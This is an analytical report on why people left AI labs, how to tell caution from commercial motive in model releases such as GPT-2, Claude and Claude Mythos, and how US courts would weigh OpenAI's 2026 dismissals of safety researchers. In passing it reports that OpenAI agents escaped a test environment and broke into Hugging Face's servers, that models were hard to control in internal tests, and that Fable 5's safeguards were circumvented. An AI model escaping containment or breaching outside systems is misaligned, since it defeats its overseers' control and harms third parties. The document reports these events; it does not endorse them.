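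The emails from the time are mostly about control. OpenAI (2024) published them while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose ones that hurt him. In 2017, he and the other founders were planning a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Zilis reported that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it. OpenAI says he also demanded to be chief executive and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract saying so.

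On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his plan would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Nine minutes later, he replied that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The following January, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he proposed moving it into Tesla, but its team didn't want to work there. He resigned within weeks.

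An objection to profit does not explain Musk's exit. He had a for-profit company registered five days before the "final straw" email, and Tesla was also for-profit. In his favour, the same email told the others to start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". At the trial, he said he objected only to turning a charity into a business, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He also admitted that xAI, the for-profit AI company he founded in 2023, carries the safety risk he thinks the profit motive creates.

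Fear of Google is a more plausible safety motive. Musk testified that he had wanted to keep companies like Google from having sole control of AI. In December 2018, ten months after leaving, he wrote that "humanity's future" was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI redacted. This would be a safety concern in the broad sense, and it could explain why he wanted OpenAI to spend billions of dollars a year, but it explains less well why he had to be in charge. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that Musk didn't trust other people with important decisions and had a rule of joining only ventures he controlled. Altman is Musk's opponent, but the emails are consistent with his testimony.

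Musk probably would not have left if the other founders had given him control. OpenAI says it came close to accepting his terms, and he would have had little reason to leave a company he ran. Safety explains the founders' refusal better than it explains his exit, since Sutskever and Brockman wrote in an email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". But they also had mixed motives, and admitted in the same email that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from objecting earlier.

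Musk's chronology also counts against the idea that he left because OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to PBS, he testified that he was enthusiastic about his co-founders at first, then lost confidence in them, and only in late 2022, more than four years after he left, thought they were "betraying their promise". That date also helped his case, because he had three years to sue and did so in 2024. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge agreed with the advisory jury that he had missed the deadline. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict doesn't establish why Musk left.

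### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research chief, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In an interview in Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), he said that he left because he couldn't trust OpenAI's leaders, and that disagreements about safety were not enough to make him leave. The Decoder reports that he gave a similar explanation in an earlier interview. He is therefore claiming a safety concern mainly in the broad sense. By 2026, attacking Altman's honesty also helped Anthropic sell itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI.

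Amodei's private notes are better evidence, because he wrote them over several years at OpenAI and marked them "Do Not Share". The New Yorker described them in April 2026. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2019, during talks over Microsoft's investment, Amodei made preserving this promise his first demand, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei says that Altman denied the provision existed, although it was in the text and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this. Amodei later wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

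By the furniture-company test, this complaint is more clearly about safety than most of those behind Altman's removal in 2023. A furniture company's chief executive might misdescribe a contract, but the company would have no promise to help a competitor build dangerous technology safely. The broken promise doesn't seem to have been enough to make Amodei leave at once, though. He stayed for about another year and a half and became vice president of research in that time.

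Amodei also had many ordinary grievances. Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* describes years of fights over power and credit. Amodei kept Brockman off the project that produced OpenAI's language models, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. When Amodei became vice president, Altman promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain to the board about Altman, which they denied.

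When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was a safety rule. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever also recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and said his overall sense was that Amodei's conditions were unfair. Sutskever had a personal stake, because as chief scientist he would have lost authority if Amodei had taken over research.

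These conditions suggest that Amodei wanted to lead, but distrust of Altman could explain at least one of them, the demand to report to the board. If Amodei thought Altman had already broken a safety promise, he would gain little by asking for another, while reporting to the board would have let him bypass Altman. Amodei's refusal to work with Brockman is harder to explain by safety, though their quarrel was partly about policy. In 2017, Amodei had considered quitting when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China.

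Before he left, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies that mainly sell products from companies that do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 25% of the first and 75% of the second. Within five years, Anthropic was lining up banks to sell its shares to the public. Anthropic may have changed as it grew and needed more money, though a cynic could say the memo was insincere. Amodei says Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses because consumer products reward addictive design. Selling to businesses has also been very lucrative, so that choice doesn't help us separate the motives.

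Distrust over safety commitments and a struggle for authority probably both contributed to Amodei's departure. He had led the work on GPT-3, so he was not trying to stop the development of large models. It is much less clear whether he would have stayed under a chief executive he trusted who still gave Brockman an important role. The colleagues who left with him may have had other reasons.

### Sutskever and Leike

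Sutskever and Leike left together but gave very different reasons. Sutskever wrote he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. Altman gave much the same reason in his announcement. Under oath in 2025, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company.

Sutskever's public praise for OpenAI is weak evidence, because six months earlier he had thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, too dishonest to keep his job. He may have changed his mind, wanted a friendly exit, or worried about the company's ban on criticism by former staff. His sworn answer is better evidence, but it was one sentence, and he still owned OpenAI shares that had risen in value since he left. He had also lost his board seat and his fight with Altman, which would give most executives a reason to leave.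 He named his new company Safe Superintelligence, but a name is weak evidence of his motive, and when a lawyer asked about the company's purpose, he said it was "to do a new and different kind of research". A safety concern may have contributed to his departure, but he hasn't said so.

Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's total.

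Those two percentages are shares of different totals, so they aren't enough to show that OpenAI broke its promise. If, hypothetically, the company's computing power had tripled, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the new total. Computing power would have had to grow tenfold for the promised amount to be only 2%. Leike's complaint therefore seems justified unless OpenAI grew that fast or planned to provide most of the computing power later. The New Yorker also reported that when he complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

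Computing power also gives a research leader influence, so Leike's complaint could reflect professional frustration as well as fear. But he had already made a broader complaint, apparently in 2023, when he emailed directors after the release of GPT-4 that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and putting products and revenue first. His resignation statement likewise asked for more work on security, monitoring and effects on society, not just more resources for his own team. He published it six days before OpenAI released most former employees from their agreements not to criticize the company, so he probably risked some of his shares. Later that month, he joined Anthropic to continue similar research at a company run by other people.

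Sutskever's departure reportedly triggered Leike's, perhaps because losing an ally convinced Leike that he would never win the argument. We don't know whether Leike would have stayed if his team had received all its computing power but OpenAI's other priorities had remained the same.

### The resignations of February 2026

In one week in February 2026, at least four senior people left or announced they were leaving three labs. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* described a pattern of people responsible for keeping AI safe leaving over ethical concerns, but the four cases it covers don't fit that pattern very well.

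Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that users had confided in the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig's concern was partly about a product and partly about whether the company would keep its promises. She left as the advertisements arrived, so her stated reason also explains the timing. Even taken at face value, her explanation could reasonably be called a concern about privacy and manipulation, and it shouldn't count as a warning about uncontrollable AI.

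Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, so ambition to lead a lab is an unlikely motive. It is unclear how much his exit had to do with Anthropic, because the letter described several connected crises, not only AI, and someone with those worries might have left many other employers.

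Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's co-founders, posted friendly farewells, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Both accounts could be partly true, since people who lose a fight at work often leave politely. Neither account supports a safety explanation, so it would be a mistake to count Wu and Ba among those who left over safety.

### The people nobody hears about

The evidence that safety concerns caused a departure is strongest for Leike, and it is also convincing for Hitzig if safety includes harm from advertising. The evidence is more mixed for Amodei and too thin for Sutskever and Sharma. For Musk, it mostly points to a dispute over control. Even if each of these departures were explained correctly, they would not show how often safety concerns make people leave AI labs, because these departures are famous partly for the reasons people gave.

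In January 2018, weeks before Musk left, Brockman told him that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. Brockman was defending his management and may have exaggerated. Hardly anyone remembers those departures, probably because people who leave for better pay rarely write open letters about it.

An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year, 10 over safety and 90 for other reasons. If five of those who left over safety and two of the others publicly explain why they left, safety will account for 71% of the public explanations but only 10% of the departures.

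Employees who leave without giving a reason may also have had safety concerns. William Saunders, who worked on Leike's team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. OpenAI's exit agreements still discouraged criticism then, so his refusal to explain is little evidence for or against a safety dispute.

Looking only at people who left also makes safety concerns seem more likely to lead to resignation than they are. Amodei stayed for about a year and a half after the dispute over Microsoft's contract, and Leike apparently stayed for at least six months after he warned the directors. Others with the same serious concerns may never have left, because they hoped to change the company, needed the money or thought a less careful person would replace them.

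At least seven people who had worked on safety at OpenAI left in the six months to May 2024. To judge whether that was unusual, an investigator would need to know how many safety researchers stayed and how many other researchers left in the same period. If both groups left at about the same rate, the departures would not show that safety staff were especially likely to leave, even if some of the seven had resigned over safety.

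## How can an analyst tell caution from commercial interest in a release decision?

Leike accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. A lab can try to answer such a charge by holding a model back, but this can also be good business. It saves computing power for existing customers, makes the model harder for competitors to copy, attracts publicity and may please regulators. A company that withholds a model for any of these reasons can truthfully add that the model is dangerous. Profit does not always favour release, so the common question of whether a lab "put safety before profit" rests on a false assumption.

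### Four ways to separate the motives

An analyst can look for choices where the motives would lead to different decisions. If Marram's only concern were a shortage of servers, it would limit how many customers used its model but let them use it for anything. If its only concern were hackers, it would vet customers and block hacking even if it had servers to spare. This method can mislead because one restriction may serve several motives. For example, vetting customers keeps out both criminals and competitors.

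An analyst can also measure how much a company gave up by being cautious, since a company that gives up a lot for its stated reason is more likely to mean it. Toner's October 2023 paper, published by CSET, her research centre at Georgetown, was about such *costly signals*. It distinguishes public commitments that are embarrassing to break, upfront costs, later costs, and upfront costs that can be recovered over time. To judge motive, the analyst needs to know the cost the decision-makers expected, which may be very different from the actual cost. Even a large sacrifice shows only that the company badly wanted something, which could have been a good reputation.

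The timing of the release can also help. Marram released its model just after its servers arrived, which suggested that safety was not its only reason for waiting. But a company often works on safeguards and servers at the same time, and may finish both in the same month. A release that follows a competitor's launch is especially hard to interpret, because the launch gives the company a commercial reason to release and can also remove a safety reason to wait. Withholding a model protects few people once they can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

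Finally, an analyst can compare companies that face the same risk but have different incentives. If a competitor with plenty of servers also withheld a similar model, a shortage of servers would be a less likely explanation for Marram's delay. However, competitors rarely have equivalent models at the same time, and they copy one another. When they behave differently, they may disagree about the danger.

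### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it did so because people might use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It published a technical paper and a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. In May, OpenAI adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time while sharing the two largest with selected partners in AI and security. It released the full model that November.

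Some of OpenAI's choices about GPT-2 count against secrecy as the main motive. It gave the full model to outside researchers, which a company guarding a trade secret would be unlikely to do. It also published a large collection of GPT-2's output, partly to help people learn to detect such text. It withheld the training code and data, which fits both secrecy and caution. None of this rules out publicity as a motive. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the release decision, said it caused "a fair amount of controversy". OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft that year, so attention was valuable.

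An analyst can infer little about OpenAI's motives from what it gave up in this decision. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models, so it lost hardly any revenue, though it did risk annoying other researchers.

The timing is more informative, because OpenAI had listed in May the factors it was considering, including evidence of misuse, demand for beneficial uses and how soon others might replicate the model. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full one. It then planned to release the full model unless the smaller ones caused harm. Because OpenAI had named these factors beforehand, they are better evidence of caution than an explanation invented afterwards would be. But OpenAI's partners had also found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New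 York Times articles, which was a reason for concern. Replication may therefore have mattered more than the safety findings, and it also weakened any commercial reason for secrecy.

Some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 also chose a staged release. Their incentives differed from OpenAI's, so unless they were just following its example, their choice is modest evidence that people in the field sincerely thought the risk was real. Caution probably influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without public attention.

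### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement. By 2022, they were running Anthropic and faced a similar choice. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

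Dario Amodei has given slightly different reasons since. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that Anthropic delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he emphasized his fear that a race would leave too little time to build such systems safely. These reasons are compatible, and both are safety concerns in the narrow sense. But Amodei gave them after the event, and Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, so a memo from summer 2022 would be better evidence.

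Publicity is an unlikely motive for this delay. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic does not seem to have announced in 2022 that it was withholding a powerful model. The decision did help its reputation later. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Time* that many people concerned with AI safety saw it as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money.

The delay looks expensive in hindsight. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Perrigo estimated that waiting had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said it "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Toner's paper counted the delay as a costly signal, one whose cost a company can't recover. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic had about 50 employees and might have struggled to run a successful product, so waiting could have seemed much cheaper then than it does now.

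Claude launched publicly in March 2023 after the market had changed, and Amodei did not attribute the launch to a new safety result. He recalled thinking, "the arms race has kicked off. So now we can release our model". Someone who had waited only to avoid starting a race would say this, but so would someone afraid of falling behind. Money may also have mattered. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Core Views on AI Safety* recalled that Claude was first deployed, in a limited way, about two months after FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, went bankrupt and a month before Google invested. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT launched, so the timing can't show whether competition or a need for money prompted Claude's release.

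These facts are mainly relevant to why Anthropic stopped waiting. Its motive for releasing Claude in 2023 could have been commercial even if its motive for withholding it in 2022 was not. OpenAI's decision to launch a similar product suggests that the two companies had different priorities, but they may have differed in their readiness to serve customers, their fear of a race, or both. Fear of a race is still the best-supported explanation for the delay, though it did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public, in March 2024.

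### Who got Claude Mythos, and why

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was "largely" because of the model's skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to organizations that maintain important software so they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

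According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike) and four makers of chips, devices or network equipment (NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

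The main rival explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public before the announcement, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and wrote that it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The Information (2026) quoted the draft and reported that Anthropic's products were already becoming less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. The draft is strong evidence because Anthropic gave this reason before anyone had accused it of hiding one.

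A shortage of computing power can explain why Anthropic did not release Mythos to everyone, but it doesn't explain the terms of access very well. A company that was only short of servers would have let its partners use the model for whatever work they would pay the most for, such as writing software. The limit to cybersecurity is therefore evidence of caution. So is the choice of partners, although several were also valuable business allies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) describes the addition of about 150 organizations in fields such as power, water and health care, each of which had to meet security standards first.

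The danger and the shortage may each have been enough on its own to prevent a general release in April. Anthropic's rules don't settle this, because according to the system card, the decision was not required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will restrict a model.

The cost of the restriction is hard to measure. The free use was worth at most about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized sales, which had reached $19 billion by the end of February. Anthropic may have given up more revenue by not selling Mythos widely, but it gave up little if it lacked the servers to do so.

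On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model for the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, as saying that the company released it then because it was "feeling more confident" in its safeguards. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, and those in Fable 5 were fairly crude. They passed most requests in high-risk areas to a weaker model, and Penn admitted that they would block some harmless ones.

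Commercial conditions had also changed. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays the theory that new computing deals had made the release possible. Fable 5 also cost customers 60% less per unit of text than Mythos Preview, perhaps because Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, though it may just have accepted a lower profit margin.

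Soon after the release, someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a US government order led Anthropic to disable the model for all its customers. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. The episode casts doubt on the safeguards, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's confidence in them was insincere.

Critics also suspect marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see the company's warnings as scaremongering to attract customers, and points out that Anthropic released a version of Mythos only two months after calling the model too dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety", but she was talking about changes to its safety policy. Neither criticism explains why partners could use Mythos only for cybersecurity.

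The evidence that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors is more specific. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also restricted *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, and gave worse answers to people building advanced AI. Anthropic at first planned to give these worse answers without telling users. It said it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but the same restriction would also protect its lead. After criticism, it agreed to pass such requests openly to a weaker model. Stratechery says that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons and calls their fit with its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If that is right, evidence of its executives' sincerity would not show that they would have made the same choices if those choices had lost the company money.

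Comparing Anthropic with its competitors could not help much in April. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If Google, which has far more computing power, restricted a similar model in the same way, that would support the safety explanation.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question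 Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) reported that neither company had announced a plan to do either.

Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The employees were anonymous, and both companies had obvious reasons to sound responsible.

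Keeping a model internal could itself be profitable. The company could use the model to speed up its own research, keep competitors from copying it, and sell products built on it without selling direct access. It could also get publicity from a model nobody else can use.

The cautious choice depends on the danger. Keeping a model internal makes sense if the companies mainly fear that criminals will misuse it, but if they fear losing control of it, they should limit their own use as well. An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

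| Later fact | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| The company limits its own staff's use of the model, or pauses training at a real cost to its research | Caution, especially about losing control |
| Its own use grows quickly while it refuses access to outside safety testers | Competitive advantage |
| It releases the model after outside testers confirm that it has fixed a specific problem | Caution |
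| It releases the model after getting new servers or losing customers to a competitor, with the problem unsolved | Commercial interest |
| It sells narrow products built on the model | Either, since these can reduce misuse and also earn money |

Internal documents could be stronger evidence than any of these facts, particularly if they showed what executives planned to do once they had enough servers. Without such documents, the best evidence of caution would be a company withholding a model from its own researchers as well as the public, even though it had the servers and customers to release it and a competitor was already selling an equally capable one.

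## How do courts treat mixed motives, and what would they ask about OpenAI's 2026 dismissals?

Employees who object to how a lab handles its models sometimes lose their jobs, and the lab usually gives a different reason. If they sue, a court has to decide how much the objection and the lab's stated reason each contributed to the dismissal. American courts use several tests for this, because different laws put the burden of proof on different sides.

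Most American employers can dismiss someone for almost any reason, even an unfair or mistaken one, unless a law forbids that particular reason. Courts therefore ask whether a forbidden reason caused the dismissal, not whether the employee deserved it. Suppose Marram dismisses an engineer a month after she warned California's attorney general about the company's model. Marram says it dismissed her for taking confidential files home, and she did take them. Whether she wins could depend on which test the court applies.

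### Who has to prove what

Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio, phoned a radio station about his school's dress code for teachers. He had also made an obscene gesture at two students and argued with cafeteria staff. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and the gesture. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a teacher in his position must show that constitutionally protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The board can still win, as it eventually did, by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Otherwise, a bad teacher could protect his job by saying something controversial.

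*Mt. Healthy* concerns free speech, which the Constitution protects only against the government, so it doesn't cover a private lab. Private employers more often face the three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a race discrimination case. The employee first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason, supported by some evidence, but doesn't have to prove that it was the real one. Finally, the employee must prove that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination. To test for pretext, the Court suggested checking whether the company had kept white employees whose misconduct was comparably serious.

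An employee who proves that the employer's stated reason is false may still lose. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a judge disbelieved a halfway house's reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor, but thought personal dislike might have motivated the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that disbelieving an employer allows a court to find discrimination but doesn't require it to. A lab that invented a safety violation to get rid of someone its chief executive disliked might win for the same reason.

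The *McDonnell Douglas* sequence works best when a decision had one true reason, but in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) there were probably two. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. Colleagues complained that she was harsh with staff, and one partner advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up. The Court decided that once she showed that her sex had played a part, the firm had to prove it would have rejected her anyway. Since Congress changed this rule in 1991, an employee wins if she proves that sex, race, colour, religion or national origin was a motivating factor, but she can't get damages or her job back if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway.

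In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Court refused to extend this approach to age discrimination. Jack Gross had to prove that his age was a but-for cause of his demotion, and the burden never shifted to his employer. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court made clear that a but-for cause doesn't have to be the only one. So Marram's engineer could win under a but-for test if she would have kept her job without the warning, even if not taking the files would also have saved it.

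Some whistleblower laws require employees to prove less. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage securities at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it. UBS dismissed him, saying it needed to cut staff. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had to show only that his report contributed to his dismissal, not that UBS meant to retaliate. UBS could then win only with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. In 2025, an appeals court threw out his jury award because the judge had told jurors that a factor contributed if it "tended to affect" the decision. A report can be the kind of thing that tends to affect dismissals without having affected this one, which is close to Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

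| Rule | Kind of case | What the employee must prove | What the employer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mt. Healthy* | A government employer punishes protected speech | The speech was a motivating factor | It would probably have made the same decision anyway |
| *McDonnell Douglas* | Discrimination without direct evidence | The stated reason is a pretext for an illegal one | Nothing, but it must give a lawful reason |
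| *Price Waterhouse*, as Congress changed it in 1991 | Discrimination by sex, race, colour, religion or national origin | The trait was a motivating factor | The same decision anyway, which only limits what the employee can recover |
| *Gross* | Age discrimination | Age was a but-for cause | Nothing |
| *Murray* | Retaliation for reporting fraud on shareholders | The report was a contributing factor | The same decision anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
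| *Lawson* and SB 53 | Retaliation against whistleblowers in California | The report was a contributing factor | The same decision anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |

### California's protection for AI safety staff

OpenAI is based in California, whose Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), a paint salesman said his manager told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong colour so the company wouldn't have to buy them back from a store. He reported this, and the company later dismissed him, citing poor sales. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove that this reason was a pretext. He could win even if poor sales were one of the company's real reasons, unless the company proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him without his report.

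The Labor Code has a gap for AI safety staff, because a dangerous model may be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this as the problem facing those who signed the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" even if nobody has broken a law. SB 53 defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, such as a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The burdens of proof are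 the same as in *Lawson*.

Both laws also limit who can receive the report. Employees can go to the authorities, to their managers or to colleagues with the power to investigate, but neither law mentions private safety organizations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post about OpenAI by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but said this didn't make the dismissals right.

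### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examine its records of the incident. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

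On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that about two weeks later Brockman signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside evaluator, and that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers two days after that. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work".

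Each researcher gave a different account of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as suggesting he had leaked its intellectual property. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied this and called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang said the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email.

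On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. They also say that board members and executives supported Balesni's work with other companies, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. They say she later clicked on a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive almost immediately. All three denied leaking information for an article in The Information about OpenAI models that were harder to monitor. They also asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and to say clearly how employees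 may do so.

OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with their recommendations.

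Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. Press coverage through October mentions no lawsuit by any of the three and no independent review of the dismissals.

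### What a court would want to know

A court would probably treat the three dismissals as separate cases, since Wang's email problem has little to do with Korbak's conversations with METR. It would first ask whether each researcher had done something the law protects. Telling a manager about a catastrophic danger could qualify, but talking to METR probably would not. OpenAI might therefore win even if it admitted dismissing Korbak for what he told METR about a safety incident.

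The two sides may therefore also contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Balesni says that OpenAI objected to how much he talked to outsiders. Both could be right if OpenAI welcomed internal criticism but disliked its staff sharing information with outsiders.

The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it fits several explanations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays a CNBC report that all three had posted about safety or pacing in September. The article in The Information appeared on 1 September, so a search for its source could have led to dismissals a month later even if nobody had minded the posts. Knowing when and why OpenAI opened its investigation would help distinguish these explanations. California law presumes retaliation only when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain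 kinds of protected conduct, and the employer can rebut that presumption.

The state's attorney general also sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the week of the dismissals. The Labor Code forbids employers from punishing someone because they believe she may talk to the authorities. No public message shows that executives feared this, but such a message would be important evidence.

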